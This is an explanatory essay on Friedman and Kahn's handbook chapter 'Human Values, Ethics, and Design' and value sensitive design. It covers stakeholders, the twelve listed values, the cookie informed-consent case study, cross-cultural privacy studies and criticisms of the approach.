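# Friedman and Kahn's Handbook Chapter "Human Values, Ethics, and Design"

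## What the chapter is and what it covers

"Human Values, Ethics, and Design" is a chapter by Batya Friedman and Peter H. Kahn, Jr. in *The Human-Computer Interaction Handbook*, edited by Julie Jacko and Andrew Sears and published by Lawrence Erlbaum Associates in 2003. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. The chapter surveys how human values such as privacy and fairness enter the design of those systems, and gives an early description of value sensitive design (VSD), an approach that accounts for human values, especially those with ethical import, throughout the design of a technology. The chapter is 25 pages long in the first edition, according to their laboratory's publication list, Value Sensitive Design's *All publications, sorted by year*. Friedman and Kahn revised it for the second edition in 2008.

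Friedman is a computing researcher at the University of Washington's Information School, with a first degree in computer science and mathematics. Kahn is a psychologist at the same university. According to Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), the two joined the computer scientist Alan Borning there in 1999, and the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab. Friedman had trained at Berkeley under Elliot Turiel, a psychologist who studied how people tell moral rules from social conventions. Turiel's distinction reappears in VSD's definition of a value.

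Friedman and Kahn open the chapter by claiming that values and ethics are now "fundamentally part of our practice" in HCI, rather than the concern of a separate field of "computer ethics". This is a generous description of HCI in 2003. Friedman and Hendry later recalled that designers then gave human values very little attention and few resources, and that Friedman and Kahn hoped to make serious work on them legitimate. HCI researchers had mostly studied one value at a time, and *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) cites studies of privacy, ownership, trust and several others. The opening claim is therefore probably best read as a statement of where Friedman and Kahn wanted the field to go. The handbook's layout fits that reading, since the second edition places the chapter under "Managing HCI and Emerging Issues", next to a chapter on cost justification, according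 to the contents list on the bookseller Fishpond's site.

Most of the detail on the chapter's ideas comes from three texts Friedman co-wrote. The 2019 book by Friedman and Hendry names the chapter's parts, quotes its list of values and cites it for the history of neighbouring fields. The 2003 text by Friedman and colleagues, subtitled "Theory and Methods", is a draft dated June of that year. Its published successor is *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), by Friedman, Kahn and Borning. The draft is close to the chapter, with some nearly identical sentences, but it is a separate work with one more author, so its definitions may not use the chapter's wording.

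### Values, ethical import and stakeholders

In the June 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues use "value" to mean what a person or group of people consider important in life. Their examples include children, friendship, good science and morning tea. They set aside the commercial sense, in which a computer's value might be its price of two thousand dollars.

Friedman had used the tea example before to make nearly the opposite point. In the introduction to a 1997 collection of essays, Friedman gave drinking tea instead of soda as an example of a personal value, then said the book was about human welfare and justice, not values of this type. Between 1997 and 2003, the definition of values widened to include such personal values. Friedman and Hendry date the change to the 2006 account, though the wider definition already appears in the 2003 draft.

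The older and narrower concern survived as an emphasis. A value with ethical import is one that bears on welfare, rights, justice or fairness. Privacy is an example. A liking for one colour of button over another is a personal taste, and an agreed technical protocol is a convention; a designer who follows VSD takes account of both, but gives priority to values with ethical import. The division comes from Turiel's psychology, which sorts social judgements into three domains:

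- **Moral** judgements, which people justify by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or welfare.
- **Conventional** judgements, about the shared habits that keep social life running smoothly.
- **Personal** judgements, about matters that people regard as their own business.

The same act can fall into different domains depending on the setting. In Western societies, most people treat wearing a bathrobe as a personal choice. If someone wears one to a dignitary's funeral, many people will see both a breach of convention and a moral wrong, because it shows disrespect. Friedman gave this as the reason for speaking of "human values" and not only "moral values". A designer who looked only for moral values would miss the personal and conventional ones that take on moral weight in a particular setting.

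The draft counts three families of ethical theory as moral: deontology, which starts from duties and rights; consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. It doesn't settle which theory a designer should use, and some moral philosophers have complained that the definition is therefore underspecified. Friedman and Hendry reply that the choice belongs to each project, and point to Aimee van Wynsberghe, who applied care ethics to robotic assistants in health care. This answer is workable, but although the definition tells designers what to look for, it doesn't tell them how to choose when two ethical theories recommend different designs.

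According to Friedman and Hendry, the alternatives to the name "value sensitive design" included "value-centered" and "value-based" design, on the model of "user-centered" design. They rejected these because both seemed to imply that values would dominate every other technical consideration. They wanted designers to use the approach alongside engineering methods that already worked well.

The most familiar of those other considerations to HCI professionals is usability, which means that a system is easy to learn and use, behaves consistently and recovers well from errors. In the draft, Friedman and colleagues separate usability from values with ethical import, using an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen. In his example, a system looks for fraud among applicants for unemployment benefits by asking them many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. The system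 might score high on usability and still be unacceptable to some people because it intrudes on their privacy.

Usability and ethics do not always conflict like this. An interface that people can adapt to their needs may be both easier to use and better for their autonomy. An election with computerised voting is fair only if every citizen of voting age can use the machine. However, a browser that asks for permission before accepting each cookie (a small file that a website stores on the user's computer) respects informed consent, but the constant questions make it almost unusable. A designer therefore cannot tell from good or poor usability test results whether a system is ethical.

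Privacy in the benefits example concerns the applicants who answer the questions. VSD distinguishes two kinds of stakeholder because the people with most at stake often never interact with the system. A direct stakeholder is a person or organisation that interacts with a system or its output. An indirect stakeholder is anyone else affected by the system's use. The standard example in the draft is computerised medical records. Designers of these systems have often thought carefully about insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses, who are direct stakeholders, but too little about patients, who are indirect stakeholders and whose privacy depends on how the system handles their records. The labels describe a relation to a particular system, so a patient who opens a medical record through a website is a direct stakeholder of that website.

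### The four parts

Friedman and Hendry describe the chapter as an early account of VSD set within a broader discussion, and they name four subjects in that discussion.

The chapter discusses how values become implicated in technological design, specifically whether designers build them into a technology, society supplies them, or the two interact. It surveys the approaches to human values, ethics and design that researchers had developed by the time it was written. It also reviews twelve human values of ethical import, including privacy, trust and calmness, and covers professional ethics, which concerns the obligations people take on as members of a profession.

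The chapter is a survey that includes VSD rather than a manual for practising it. Friedman and Kahn seem to have seen it that way too. In the June 2003 draft, they and Borning cite the chapter as a sign of VSD's growing visibility in HCI, but say that the literature still lacked an overarching account of the approach.

### The four approaches it reviews

The worry that people would let machines decide which questions they ask predates all the fields the chapter reviews. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned against worshipping our gadgets as masters. In 1972 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that technologists ask whether a thing will work, while a simple person asks whether it is good. By the mid to late 1980s four research communities were working on parts of the problem: computer ethics, social informatics, computer-supported cooperative work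 and participatory design. The June 2003 draft and the 2006 account both describe each community in one sentence and refer the reader to the chapter for a full review. Friedman and Hendry, citing the chapter, say more about who was in each community and what it left undone.

A reader should be a little careful with this comparison because the founders of VSD drew it and had an interest in finding a gap, and because it describes the four communities as they stood around the 1990s. Friedman and Hendry note that participatory design has kept developing vigorously since. Still, the claim of novelty is modest. In the draft, Friedman and colleagues say that VSD shares many interests and techniques with all four approaches, and they claim only that its combination of eight features is unique.

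**Computer ethics** was mainly the work of applied moral philosophers. They used existing moral theory to clarify the problems that computers raised and, where they thought it appropriate, to prescribe norms of behaviour. They also asked whether computers stretched old ethical concepts such as privacy and agency. James Moor, for instance, asked in 1979 whether there are decisions that computers should never make. A good answer would help a court or a hospital decide what to keep in human hands, but it would not show an engineer how to build the rest of the system. Friedman and Hendry criticise the philosophical work as a whole for giving designers little guidance. VSD responds by being proactive, bringing the analysis of values into a project at the start, while the design can still change, and continuing it throughout.

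Researchers in **social informatics**, most of them social scientists who had not yet adopted that label, studied technologies already in use. They found that when an organisation introduced computers, the computers changed how people worked and communicated, and people reasserted their own values by working around technical features that did not suit them. Friedman and Hendry attribute no favoured value to this community, but they credit it with the groundwork for VSD's view that technology and human values shape each other. A study of a deployed system comes too late to change that system's first design, however, and here too the founders of VSD found little that a designer could act on. They add the step from explaining a system's effects to designing with those effects in mind.

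The other two communities did design things. Researchers in **computer-supported cooperative work** (CSCW) built systems to help people collaborate, at first mostly computer professionals in fairly small groups, sometimes at a distance from each other. Cooperation was the obvious value, but privacy, autonomy, ownership, security and trust also came up because colleagues who share a system can watch and interrupt one another. Some of this work dealt directly with conflicts between values. The draft describes a notification service by Ludwin Fuchs, part of a collaborative work system, that was built to rank one person's wish for privacy above other group members' wish to know what that person is doing. People were therefore designing for values before VSD, and its founders do not claim otherwise. They want to widen the range of settings and values that designers consider. CSCW kept to the workplace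 and to values that arise in group work, whereas Friedman and colleagues want designers to consider education, the home, commerce, online communities and public life too.

**Participatory design** came largely from Scandinavia, where strong labour unions and co-determination laws, which give employees a say in how a firm is run, made it natural to ask workers about the systems they would have to use. Its practitioners brought workers' knowledge and sense of how the work is really done into the design process. They were committed to workplace democracy and human welfare, and they developed techniques for dealing with unequal power among participants. Participatory design had the clearest moral commitments of the four approaches. Friedman and colleagues propose widening these commitments from participation and democracy to all human values, especially those with moral import.

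The idea of the indirect stakeholder probably makes the biggest practical difference here. Workplace participatory design involves the people who will work with a system in designing it. A hospital could follow this approach faithfully by inviting nurses and clerks to help design a records system, and still never speak to patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

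## How to find the values a design affects

### How values enter a technology

Designers looking for the values in a system need a view of how those values got there, because that determines how much of the result is their responsibility. In the June 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues describe three positions. The endogenous position is that designers build values into a technology, and those values remain in it wherever it is used. The exogenous position is that social forces determine which values a technology serves, whatever its features. Friedman and Kahn hold the interactional position, that design features favour some values and hinder others, while how people use the technology depends on their goals. Friedman and Hendry cite the 2003 chapter for this view. They also write that features can "embody" values, but only to some extent, which doesn't commit them to the endogenous position.

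The simplest example in the draft is a screwdriver. It turns screws well, and people also use it as a poker, a pry bar or a tool for digging up weeds. It makes a poor ladle or pillow. Its shape limits what people can do with it, and within those limits, how they use it depends on their goals.

The software example is an online calendar that shows colleagues the details of each other's appointments, which makes accountability easy but privacy difficult. Suppose a manager uses it to check how staff spend their afternoons. On the endogenous position, the designers are to blame for the monitoring because they built a monitoring tool. On the exogenous position, the manager and the firm's culture are responsible, not the designers, and the remedy is a new office policy. On the interactional position, both sides bear some responsibility, because the manager chose to monitor people and the designers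 chose to display full details when a plain "busy" would often have been enough to arrange a meeting.

Designers are also responsible for a system after its release. They can't foresee every use, so they need to watch what people do with the system and revise it. Friedman and colleagues give ordinary software updates as the typical case. Sometimes it is best to withdraw the technology. Friedman and Hendry imagine a team that studies an electronic voting machine with no reliable chain of custody and recommends going back to the mechanical, paper-based system.

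Most people probably hold something close to the exogenous position. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) describes it as conventional wisdom that ethics concerns only human conduct, and discusses approaches that allow for an ethics of computer systems separate from an ethics of using them. Friedman and Kahn partly agree with these approaches. On their view, a designer can criticise the calendar's features before anyone misuses them, but can't work out the effects from the features alone. This is hard to disagree with, but it gives no rule for dividing blame between designers and users. In practice, it means a designer has to study both the technology and the people.

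### Which values to look for

The chapter lists twelve values with ethical import. The definitions below are shortened from the June 2003 draft, which has the same twelve.

| Value | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological wellbeing |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess an object or information, use it, manage it, earn income from it and bequeath it |
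| Privacy | A person's claim or right to determine what information about them can reach others |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups, whether it comes from society, from the technology or from later use |
| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
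| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways that people believe will help them reach their goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement by a competent person who understands what is at stake and is free to refuse |
| Accountability | Properties that let others trace an action to the person, people or institution responsible |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, through both continuity and change |
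| Calmness | A peaceful and composed psychological state |
| Environmental sustainability | Keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations |

The first nine values on the list are based on deontological and consequentialist ethics, which Friedman and Hendry consider one of the list's limitations. Friedman and Kahn added identity, calmness and environmental sustainability, which were not traditional values in HCI, partly to show that their framework could lead designers into new areas.

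The values in the table overlap, and Friedman and Kahn separate them only because each has its own language and literature. Informed consent, for example, protects privacy and supports autonomy and trust, so a single dialogue box can involve four of the table's entries. The list is also incomplete. Friedman and Kahn name kindness, humour, friendship and musicality among many other candidates, and doubt that any chapter-length list could be complete. In the 2006 account, Friedman and colleagues added a thirteenth value, courtesy, which means treating people with politeness and consideration.

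It is less clear how much priority the twelve values should get. Friedman and Kahn wrote in the chapter that by including these values they were suggesting "they have a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Friedman and Hendry later explained that "they" meant human values in general and that the wording was unfortunately ambiguous. But a less ambiguous version of the sentence in the June 2003 draft gives that claim to the twelve listed values. By 2006 the sentence was gone, and Friedman and colleagues called the table a heuristic for suggesting values to consider. The founders seem to have become more cautious about the list, and a designer should follow the later advice.

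### How values relate to usability

A designer also has to work out how each value fits with making the system easy to use. In the draft, Friedman and colleagues identify four possible relations:

- A design can be good for both, like an adaptable interface.
- A design can be good for usability at the expense of an ethical value. A surveillance system that is very easy to operate undermines privacy.
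- A design can be good for an ethical value at the expense of usability, like a browser that asks permission for every cookie.
- An ethical value can depend on usability, as fairness does with voting machines.

Knowing which relation applies is useful because the same usability work can have opposite ethical effects. Making the surveillance system easier to use worsens an ethical problem, while making the voting machine easier to use removes one. With the cookie prompts, the designer has to look for another design or, as Friedman and colleagues put it, give ground judiciously on one side. The boundary between usability and ethics isn't sharp, though, since universal usability is itself on the list of values, and the cookie project's researchers ended up treating a usability problem as a failure of consent.

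### The three investigations, worked through on cookies

VSD divides the work into three kinds of investigation. A conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, defines each value and considers how to trade one against another. An empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements of behaviour. A technical investigation studies the technology, either by analysing how existing mechanisms support or hinder a value or by building new ones. For example, some office video systems show blurred images and others show sharp ones. An engineer can tell from the systems alone that they strike different balances between a worker's privacy and colleagues' wish to know who is in.

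A loose definition in the conceptual work can misdirect a whole project. In an earlier analysis of trust online, Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe proposed that people trust when others could harm them but they believe those others would not. A US advisory board on computer science had instead used "trustworthy" for systems that perform as expected, for instance by being secure and reliable. A shopping site could meet the board's definition even if its owner planned to cheat customers.

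Designers can begin with any of the three investigations, and Friedman and Hendry say one critique is wrong to suggest that the conceptual one must come first. In the cookie project, Friedman and her colleagues, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, did begin with the conceptual investigation, asking what the value of informed consent required of a web browser. A cookie lets a website recognise a returning browser, and a third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one the person is visiting, such as an advertiser's. In a 2000 Federal Trade Commission report cited in the draft, 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

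**The criteria.** The researchers drew on the Belmont Report, a set of American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria. The first two make consent "informed":

- Disclosure means giving accurate information about the likely benefits and harms. A fuller version in the University of Washington's *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), a lecture on the project, adds what a site will collect, who will see it, how long the site will keep it, what it will use it for and how it will protect the person's identity.
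- Comprehension means that the person interprets this information accurately, which requires plain language.

The other three make it "consent":

- Voluntariness means that nobody controls or coerces the choice. Coercion can be subtle, for instance when there is only one reasonable way to get a service that a person needs.
- Competence means having the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to give consent, which a child may lack.
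- Agreement means a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten (2001) applied the criteria to five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, beginning in 1995. In this retrospective technical investigation, they found that the browsers had improved but that six problems remained.

According to the lecture, Netscape 1.1 accepted cookies in April 1995 without showing the user anything and had no setting to stop it. From 1996 users of both browsers could decline cookies one at a time, and from 1997 they could turn them off altogether. In early 2001 Netscape 6.01 let people inspect a cookie, delete it and block cookies from particular domains. Every version accepted all cookies by default, so most of the improvements helped only people who already knew there were cookies to refuse.

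The default was one of the six problems. The other five, with the remedies proposed in the lecture, were:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The browser didn't adequately explain what a site would use a cookie for, or how this might help or harm the user | Add fields to the dialogue box for purpose, benefits and risks |
| The cookie settings were at least three menu levels down | Move them near the top of a menu with a meaningful name, such as "Privacy and Security" |
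| Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies one by one | Add a clearly labelled option to decline them all |
| Users couldn't control how long a cookie stayed on their machine | Let them delete it or change its expiry date |
| No browser alerted users when a site wanted to use a cookie, as opposed to storing one | None: the slide has only question marks |

The lecture recommends a default setting that preserves consent without overwhelming the user with questions, and suggests that novices and experts probably need different defaults. It also concedes that some remedies were difficult or no longer possible because they required changes outside the browser, which is the project's best argument for considering values early.

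Most of these problems concern disclosure and agreement. Voluntariness and competence are harder to build into a browser, because it can't easily detect whether a site has a reasonable competitor or whether a child is using it.

The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click an entry to read about that cookie and manage it immediately.

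According to the 2006 account, early versions supported informed consent in ways that made them harder to use. In the empirical investigation, the researchers tried their designs on users and found that they needed a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Constant requests for consent on trivial matters can undermine consent, because people may be numb by the time a serious request arrives, or may start to accept or decline by rote.

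A short calculation shows the scale of the problem. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a person visits 40 websites a day, each site tries to set 5 cookies, and the browser asks about every one:

- 40 × 5 = 200 questions a day.
- At 5 seconds each, the answers take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes a day and 100 hours a year.
- At 30 seconds each, enough to read a short statement of purpose, benefits and risks, they take 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes a day.
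- If the person uses the sidebar instead and opens only 4 suspicious entries, at 30 seconds each, the cost is 2 minutes a day.

The third line shows that better disclosure makes the distraction worse, because there is more to read each time. The sidebar avoids this, but in the example 196 cookies arrive without any explicit decision, and it's debatable whether ignoring a coloured entry in a sidebar counts as agreeing to it. Friedman and colleagues claim only "reasonable support" for informed consent, which seems about right.

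Websites later began asking for consent themselves and faced the same trade-off. In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) inspected 191 cookie consent interfaces for dark patterns, meaning design choices that steer or mislead people. They then showed 1,109 participants one of 12 versions of a consent notice while they shopped on a mock website. The design that best met several objectives blocked the page until the person responded, showed the cookie options within the notice and kept a button on screen for changing the decision later. That button provides the ongoing agreement that Friedman's team wanted. Blocking the page is harder to reconcile with minimal distraction, although asking once per site still interrupts people far less often than asking once per cookie.

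### Where the analysis goes wrong

An analysis can fail from the start if it leaves out some of the people a design affects. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested whether a large screen showing a live view of a plaza and fountain could give office workers some of the benefits of a window. In early results, participants looked at the screen as often as at a real window, though the window relieved mild stress more when they looked for 30 seconds or longer. A team that studied only the office workers, and not the people in the plaza, might well have concluded that the screen was a modest improvement on a blank wall and harmed nobody.

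However, the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza. The researchers recognised early on that these passers-by were indirect stakeholders, and they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, regardless of whether the image went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. The preliminary finding in the June 2003 draft was that people watching from the office worried less than the people they watched. By 2006 this difference held only among men. A designer who asked only the office workers would therefore have underestimated the concerns of the men outside.

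The opposite difficulty is knowing where to stop, because for some designs almost everyone alive is an indirect stakeholder. The 2006 account's rule of thumb is to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This helps designers list stakeholders but not weigh their interests. A designer still has to decide whether better moods for a few office workers justify filming hundreds of strangers, and Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that VSD has no principled framework for such decisions.

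Designers can also misuse the list of values as a checklist. A browser team in 1996 could have checked off informed consent because users could by then decline a cookie, but the team would have missed nearly everything that the five criteria revealed. Friedman and Hendry also warn that any fixed list risks privileging its own values and the groups who feel well represented by them, and some critics charge that this one reflects Western liberal values. The procedure in the 2006 account reduces the risk by introducing the list late. The designer identifies the stakeholders, works out how the system might benefit or harm each group, and only then matches those benefits and harms to values, using the table as a prompt.

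Interviews can also mislead if researchers only ask people what privacy or trust means to them, because people hold many ideas that they can't state directly. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking about a concrete situation and then asking "why?" more than once. For example, an older person dislikes a video system that would let relatives see into the home. When first asked why, the person says that the relatives can know a visitor has come, but shouldn't know who it is. When asked why again, the person explains that the visitor might be a new friend, which is none of the family's business. A designer who heard only about the dislike might have scrapped the system, but the first answer suggests showing that someone is there without showing who.

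Designers can learn of some values only from the people involved. Borning and colleagues worked on UrbanSim, a program that simulates decades of city growth for planners and residents. They chose to build in fairness, accountability and democracy, but the stakeholders also cared about freight mobility, short commutes, minimal government intervention and walkable neighbourhoods, none of which is on the chapter's list of values. To produce useful results about walking, the program had to model the city at a finer spatial scale than car traffic alone required.

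## How to decide whether a value holds across cultures

A team that interviews people in one country has to judge how far the answers apply in another. In the June 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues start from a claim in psychology that certain values are universal, citing earlier work by Turiel and Kahn. People in all cultures hold these values, but how they express them can vary a lot with place and time. Friedman and colleagues don't say, when they make this claim, which of their twelve listed values are universal.

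### Abstract and concrete descriptions

"Human Values, Ethics, and Design" uses privacy among the Inuit as an example. Most Western homes protect privacy with separate rooms. An igloo has none, but Inuit living in one have conventions that secure some forms of privacy. A visitor's conclusion about whether the Inuit value privacy would therefore depend on whether the visitor looked only for bedroom doors or for any way of limiting what others see and hear.

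Friedman and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, the more concretely someone describes a value, in terms of particular acts, the more variation between cultures they will find, and the more abstractly they describe it, the more universals. The table applies this rule to privacy. Only the row on separate rooms comes from the draft, and the others are illustrations.

| Description of privacy | Likely result of comparing cultures |
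|---|---|
| People can keep some things about themselves from others | Probably true everywhere |
| People who share a home can be unobserved at certain times | Common, with differences over when and by whom |
| People who share a home have separate rooms | Usual in the West, but not in an igloo |
| People knock before opening a bedroom door | Varies between households on the same street |

The rule explains how two researchers can study the same society and disagree about whether its members value privacy. It also makes universals too easy to find, because anyone who meets a counterexample can make the description more abstract until the counterexample no longer applies. "People care about some things more than others" is true in every culture but doesn't help a designer. In a fair test, researchers therefore settle on a description before looking at the evidence, and choose one that some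 culture could reject.

### What people value and what is right

In a 2008 summary of VSD, Friedman made a moral claim that is easy to confuse with the psychological one. Friedman wrote that VSD is mainly concerned with values such as well-being, dignity, justice and human rights, and that these have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. In Friedman's example, slavery doesn't become morally acceptable just because a group believes in it and practises it. Friedman adapted much of the summary from the 2003 chapter and the 2006 account but didn't mark which sentences came from which, so it's unclear whether the moral claim comes from the chapter.

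Neither claim entails the other. If every society had once approved of slavery, slavery would still have been wrong on Friedman's view. The draft contains the general principle that facts alone don't entail values, or that "is" doesn't imply "ought".

A value's moral standing doesn't show that every culture holds it, either. Freedom from slavery can have moral standing even in a society that rejects it. The slavery example works only if some group does reject the value, which makes it hard to call freedom universal as well. A defender could reply that slaveholders valued freedom for themselves. That is probably true of most of them, but it leaves out the dispute over whose freedom counted. Designers face the same problem. An office manager and a stranger crossing the plaza outside may both value privacy but disagree completely about whether the stranger has any claim to it when a camera is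 running. Designers therefore have reason to ask whom a value covers as well as whether people hold it.

The slavery example also only partly supports Friedman's claim. It shows that a group's approval doesn't settle whether a practice is right. Someone could accept this and still doubt that dignity or rights are valid independently of all human opinion. Answering that doubt would require an ethical theory, which VSD doesn't supply.

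The difference between the empirical and moral claims matters most when people accept something harmful. Interviewers might find that nearly everyone in a country, including members of a minority, accepts a lending system that refuses loans to that minority. The interviews would be good evidence of what people there value, but only the moral claim would give the designer a reason not to build the system.

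### Whether a universal value can guide a design

A value that every culture accepts might be too vague to help anyone build anything. The plaza camera from the office window study is a convenient test. Take the value to be "people have some say over what others learn about them", which is abstract enough to be a plausible universal, and compare four possible designs:

- The camera films the plaza and nobody tells the people crossing it.
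- The camera films the plaza, with a sign at each entrance and an easy way round.
- The camera films the plaza, but the screen blurs every figure.
- The office gets a screen showing a recorded landscape.

The value rules out the secret camera, since people who don't know about it have no say. To choose among the other three, the team also needs facts about the people on the plaza, such as whether they read signs, whether someone in a wheelchair could realistically take the way round, and whether they mind a stranger seeing their face or only whom they are with. These facts concern the value's concrete expression, which differs between cultures.

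Designers can use an abstract value to rule out some designs, but they need local knowledge to choose among the rest. Friedman and colleagues seem to intend the two levels to be used this way, since they recommend working at either one depending on the problem. A team could describe the value specifically enough to rule out at least one design under serious consideration, then ask people in each place whether they accept the description and whom they think it covers. If no wording both rules out a design and wins agreement everywhere, the team should treat the value as local.

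In the 2008 summary, Friedman recommends building flexibility into a system's underlying architecture so that the team can change it after release if values conflict unexpectedly. For local values, a team could use the same flexibility to give different countries different default settings. This suits customs better than matters of justice, because it would be hard to defend a setting that prevents discrimination in one country but allows it in another.

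### Swedish and American judgements about a camera

The founders of VSD have collected some evidence on how a value varies across cultures. In *Personlig integritet*, Friedman, Hook and colleagues (2008) repeated and extended the American plaza study on a university campus in a major Swedish city. The title is the usual Swedish term for privacy and literally means "personal integrity". A video camera filmed a busy public walkway, and a screen in a room overlooking it showed the scene live. The researchers recruited people as they walked through, collected 350 surveys and held 30 interviews. They compared the answers with those from the American study, which had surveyed 750 passers-by.

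The Swedes were substantially more concerned about privacy in public places than the Americans. Women were generally more concerned than men in both countries, but the gap was larger in the United States.

The sample sizes give a rough idea of how firm these results can be. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split, and with equal numbers of men and women, a difference would have to be about this large before chance became an unlikely explanation:

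- Between the two countries: 6 percentage points.
- Between Swedish women and Swedish men: 10 percentage points.
- Between the Swedish gender gap and the American one: 13 percentage points.

The numbers therefore allow a much more precise comparison of the two countries than of their gender gaps. Larger samples would not fix the other weaknesses. People crossing a campus aren't typical of a country. The Americans had answered by June 2003, so if the Swedes answered a few years later, timing could explain part of the difference.

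The study is weak evidence both for and against universality. Its results fit the view that Swedes and Americans share a value and express it differently, but they fit equally well with the view that *personlig integritet* and privacy are two overlapping values, which a survey treats as one by translating the word. Sweden and the United States are also both rich Western democracies, so a value they share might be missing elsewhere. A comparison with a society whose way of life is very different would be a harder test, provided the researchers let people there say that a passer-by has no claim over the image at all.

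More concern doesn't necessarily mean that people value privacy more. Swedes might value it just as much as Americans do but have less trust in whoever is watching. The result is still useful to designers, because a team that relied on the American survey when planning a similar screen in Sweden would have underestimated the opposition. But the team would have been right to expect more concern among women, and now has some reason to check for this in a third country.

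### Objections from particular cultures

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that a ready-made list of values leads researchers to project those values onto the people they study. They wanted researchers to start with people's experience and discover values there. Friedman and Hendry accept that stakeholder groups could draw up their own lists, but reply that without any list, each project would have to define its values from scratch, and designers who ignore values would have one less reminder to consider them.

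Friedman and Hendry compare this with a dispute in the capabilities approach, a theory that judges societies by what their members are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum favours a well-defined list of capabilities for every country to write into its constitution. According to the secondary literature, the economist Amartya Sen would let each group select and weigh its own. The comparison helps show that people can prefer local lists without doubting universal values, since Sen's reason is respect for people's agency. Someone who believes in universal values can also adopt Le Dantec's method without giving up that belief, because if privacy is universal, researchers who start from lived experience should keep finding it.

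Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011), in *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, studied how 11 Arab people used technology in long-distance romantic relationships. The participants' habits resembled those that earlier researchers had found in the West, but with important differences, which Alsheikh and colleagues traced to what Arabic culture expects of men and women. The participants used the technology to play conventional roles that met these expectations. In an earlier workshop paper on Arab couples, *Understanding online communication through Arab eyes*, Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh (2010) argued that designers build Western values into communication technology, while Arabic values affect how people use and adapt it.

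A study of eleven people can show that a difference exists but not how common it is. VSD would predict much of what the study found. People share the wish for intimacy, express it in different ways, and put a technology to their own purposes. But VSD doesn't settle what a designer should do next. A designer who puts equality between men and women first might avoid features that make conventional roles easier to play, while one who puts the participants' own values first would build them. Agreement that everyone values intimacy doesn't help to choose between these approaches, so the question of whose values, raised in the paper's title, remains open.

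Friedman and Hendry's general answer is that researchers who work from a particular culture's perspective must establish its basis and bring out its moral side. This is fair only if they ask the same of Western designers, which they do to some extent. They describe VSD's treatment of stakeholders as even-handed and "largely individualistic", and wonder how it would work in hierarchical or communal societies.

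The most telling objection came from Borning, who had co-written both the June 2003 draft and the 2006 account. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argued that VSD claimed too much in several respects and that this discouraged people from adopting it. They recommended that VSD temper its position on universal values and put its lists of values in context. They also wanted publications to give participants a stronger voice and make the researchers' voice easier to recognise.

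They were right that VSD can do without much of the universality claim. The cookie project needed informed consent to matter to people who used web browsers at the time, mostly in the United States, and its five criteria didn't depend on every culture valuing consent. A designer who doubts that any values are universal can identify stakeholders, interview them and analyse the technology just as well. Friedman and Hendry report that papers on VSD projects now often include a "researcher stance" section, in which the researchers describe their own background and values, as Borning and Muller had recommended. This makes a Western bias easier for readers to spot, though it doesn't remove it.

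### The missing ethical theory

While these critics found VSD too universal, several moral philosophers found it too permissive. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD has no explicit ethical theory for trading one value against another, and that designers might infer what they ought to build directly from what people value. In the Swedish study, for example, greater concern among Swedes doesn't prove that the camera wrongs them more, so it isn't enough to justify taking the camera down in Sweden and leaving it up in the United States.

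Engineers have a more practical version of the same worry. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman described technically trained people who say they aren't moral philosophers and ask how they are supposed to know right from wrong.

Friedman and Hendry leave the choice of theory to each project because philosophers are unlikely to settle their disagreements soon, and people will keep building technology in the meantime. Besides van Wynsberghe's use of care ethics, they cite Cummings, who applied just war theory to the interface of a missile system, and Yetim, who proposed using discourse ethics to decide which stakeholders have a legitimate say. Discourse ethics tests a norm by whether everyone affected could agree to it in open discussion.

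These projects show that designers can combine VSD with a specific ethical theory. They don't resolve Manders-Huits's criticism, because the choice of theory can decide the result before the design work begins. Just war theory permits some weapons, but a pacifist who followed VSD with the same care would refuse to design the missile interface, and VSD gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

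Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn went further and proposed moving from VSD to "virtuous practice design". Umbrello responded in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* that the two are compatible and that attention to virtuous practice would strengthen VSD. Umbrello is probably right, since VSD rules out so little. But Manders-Huits criticized the same openness that lets VSD absorb rival approaches.

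### How the founders' position has changed

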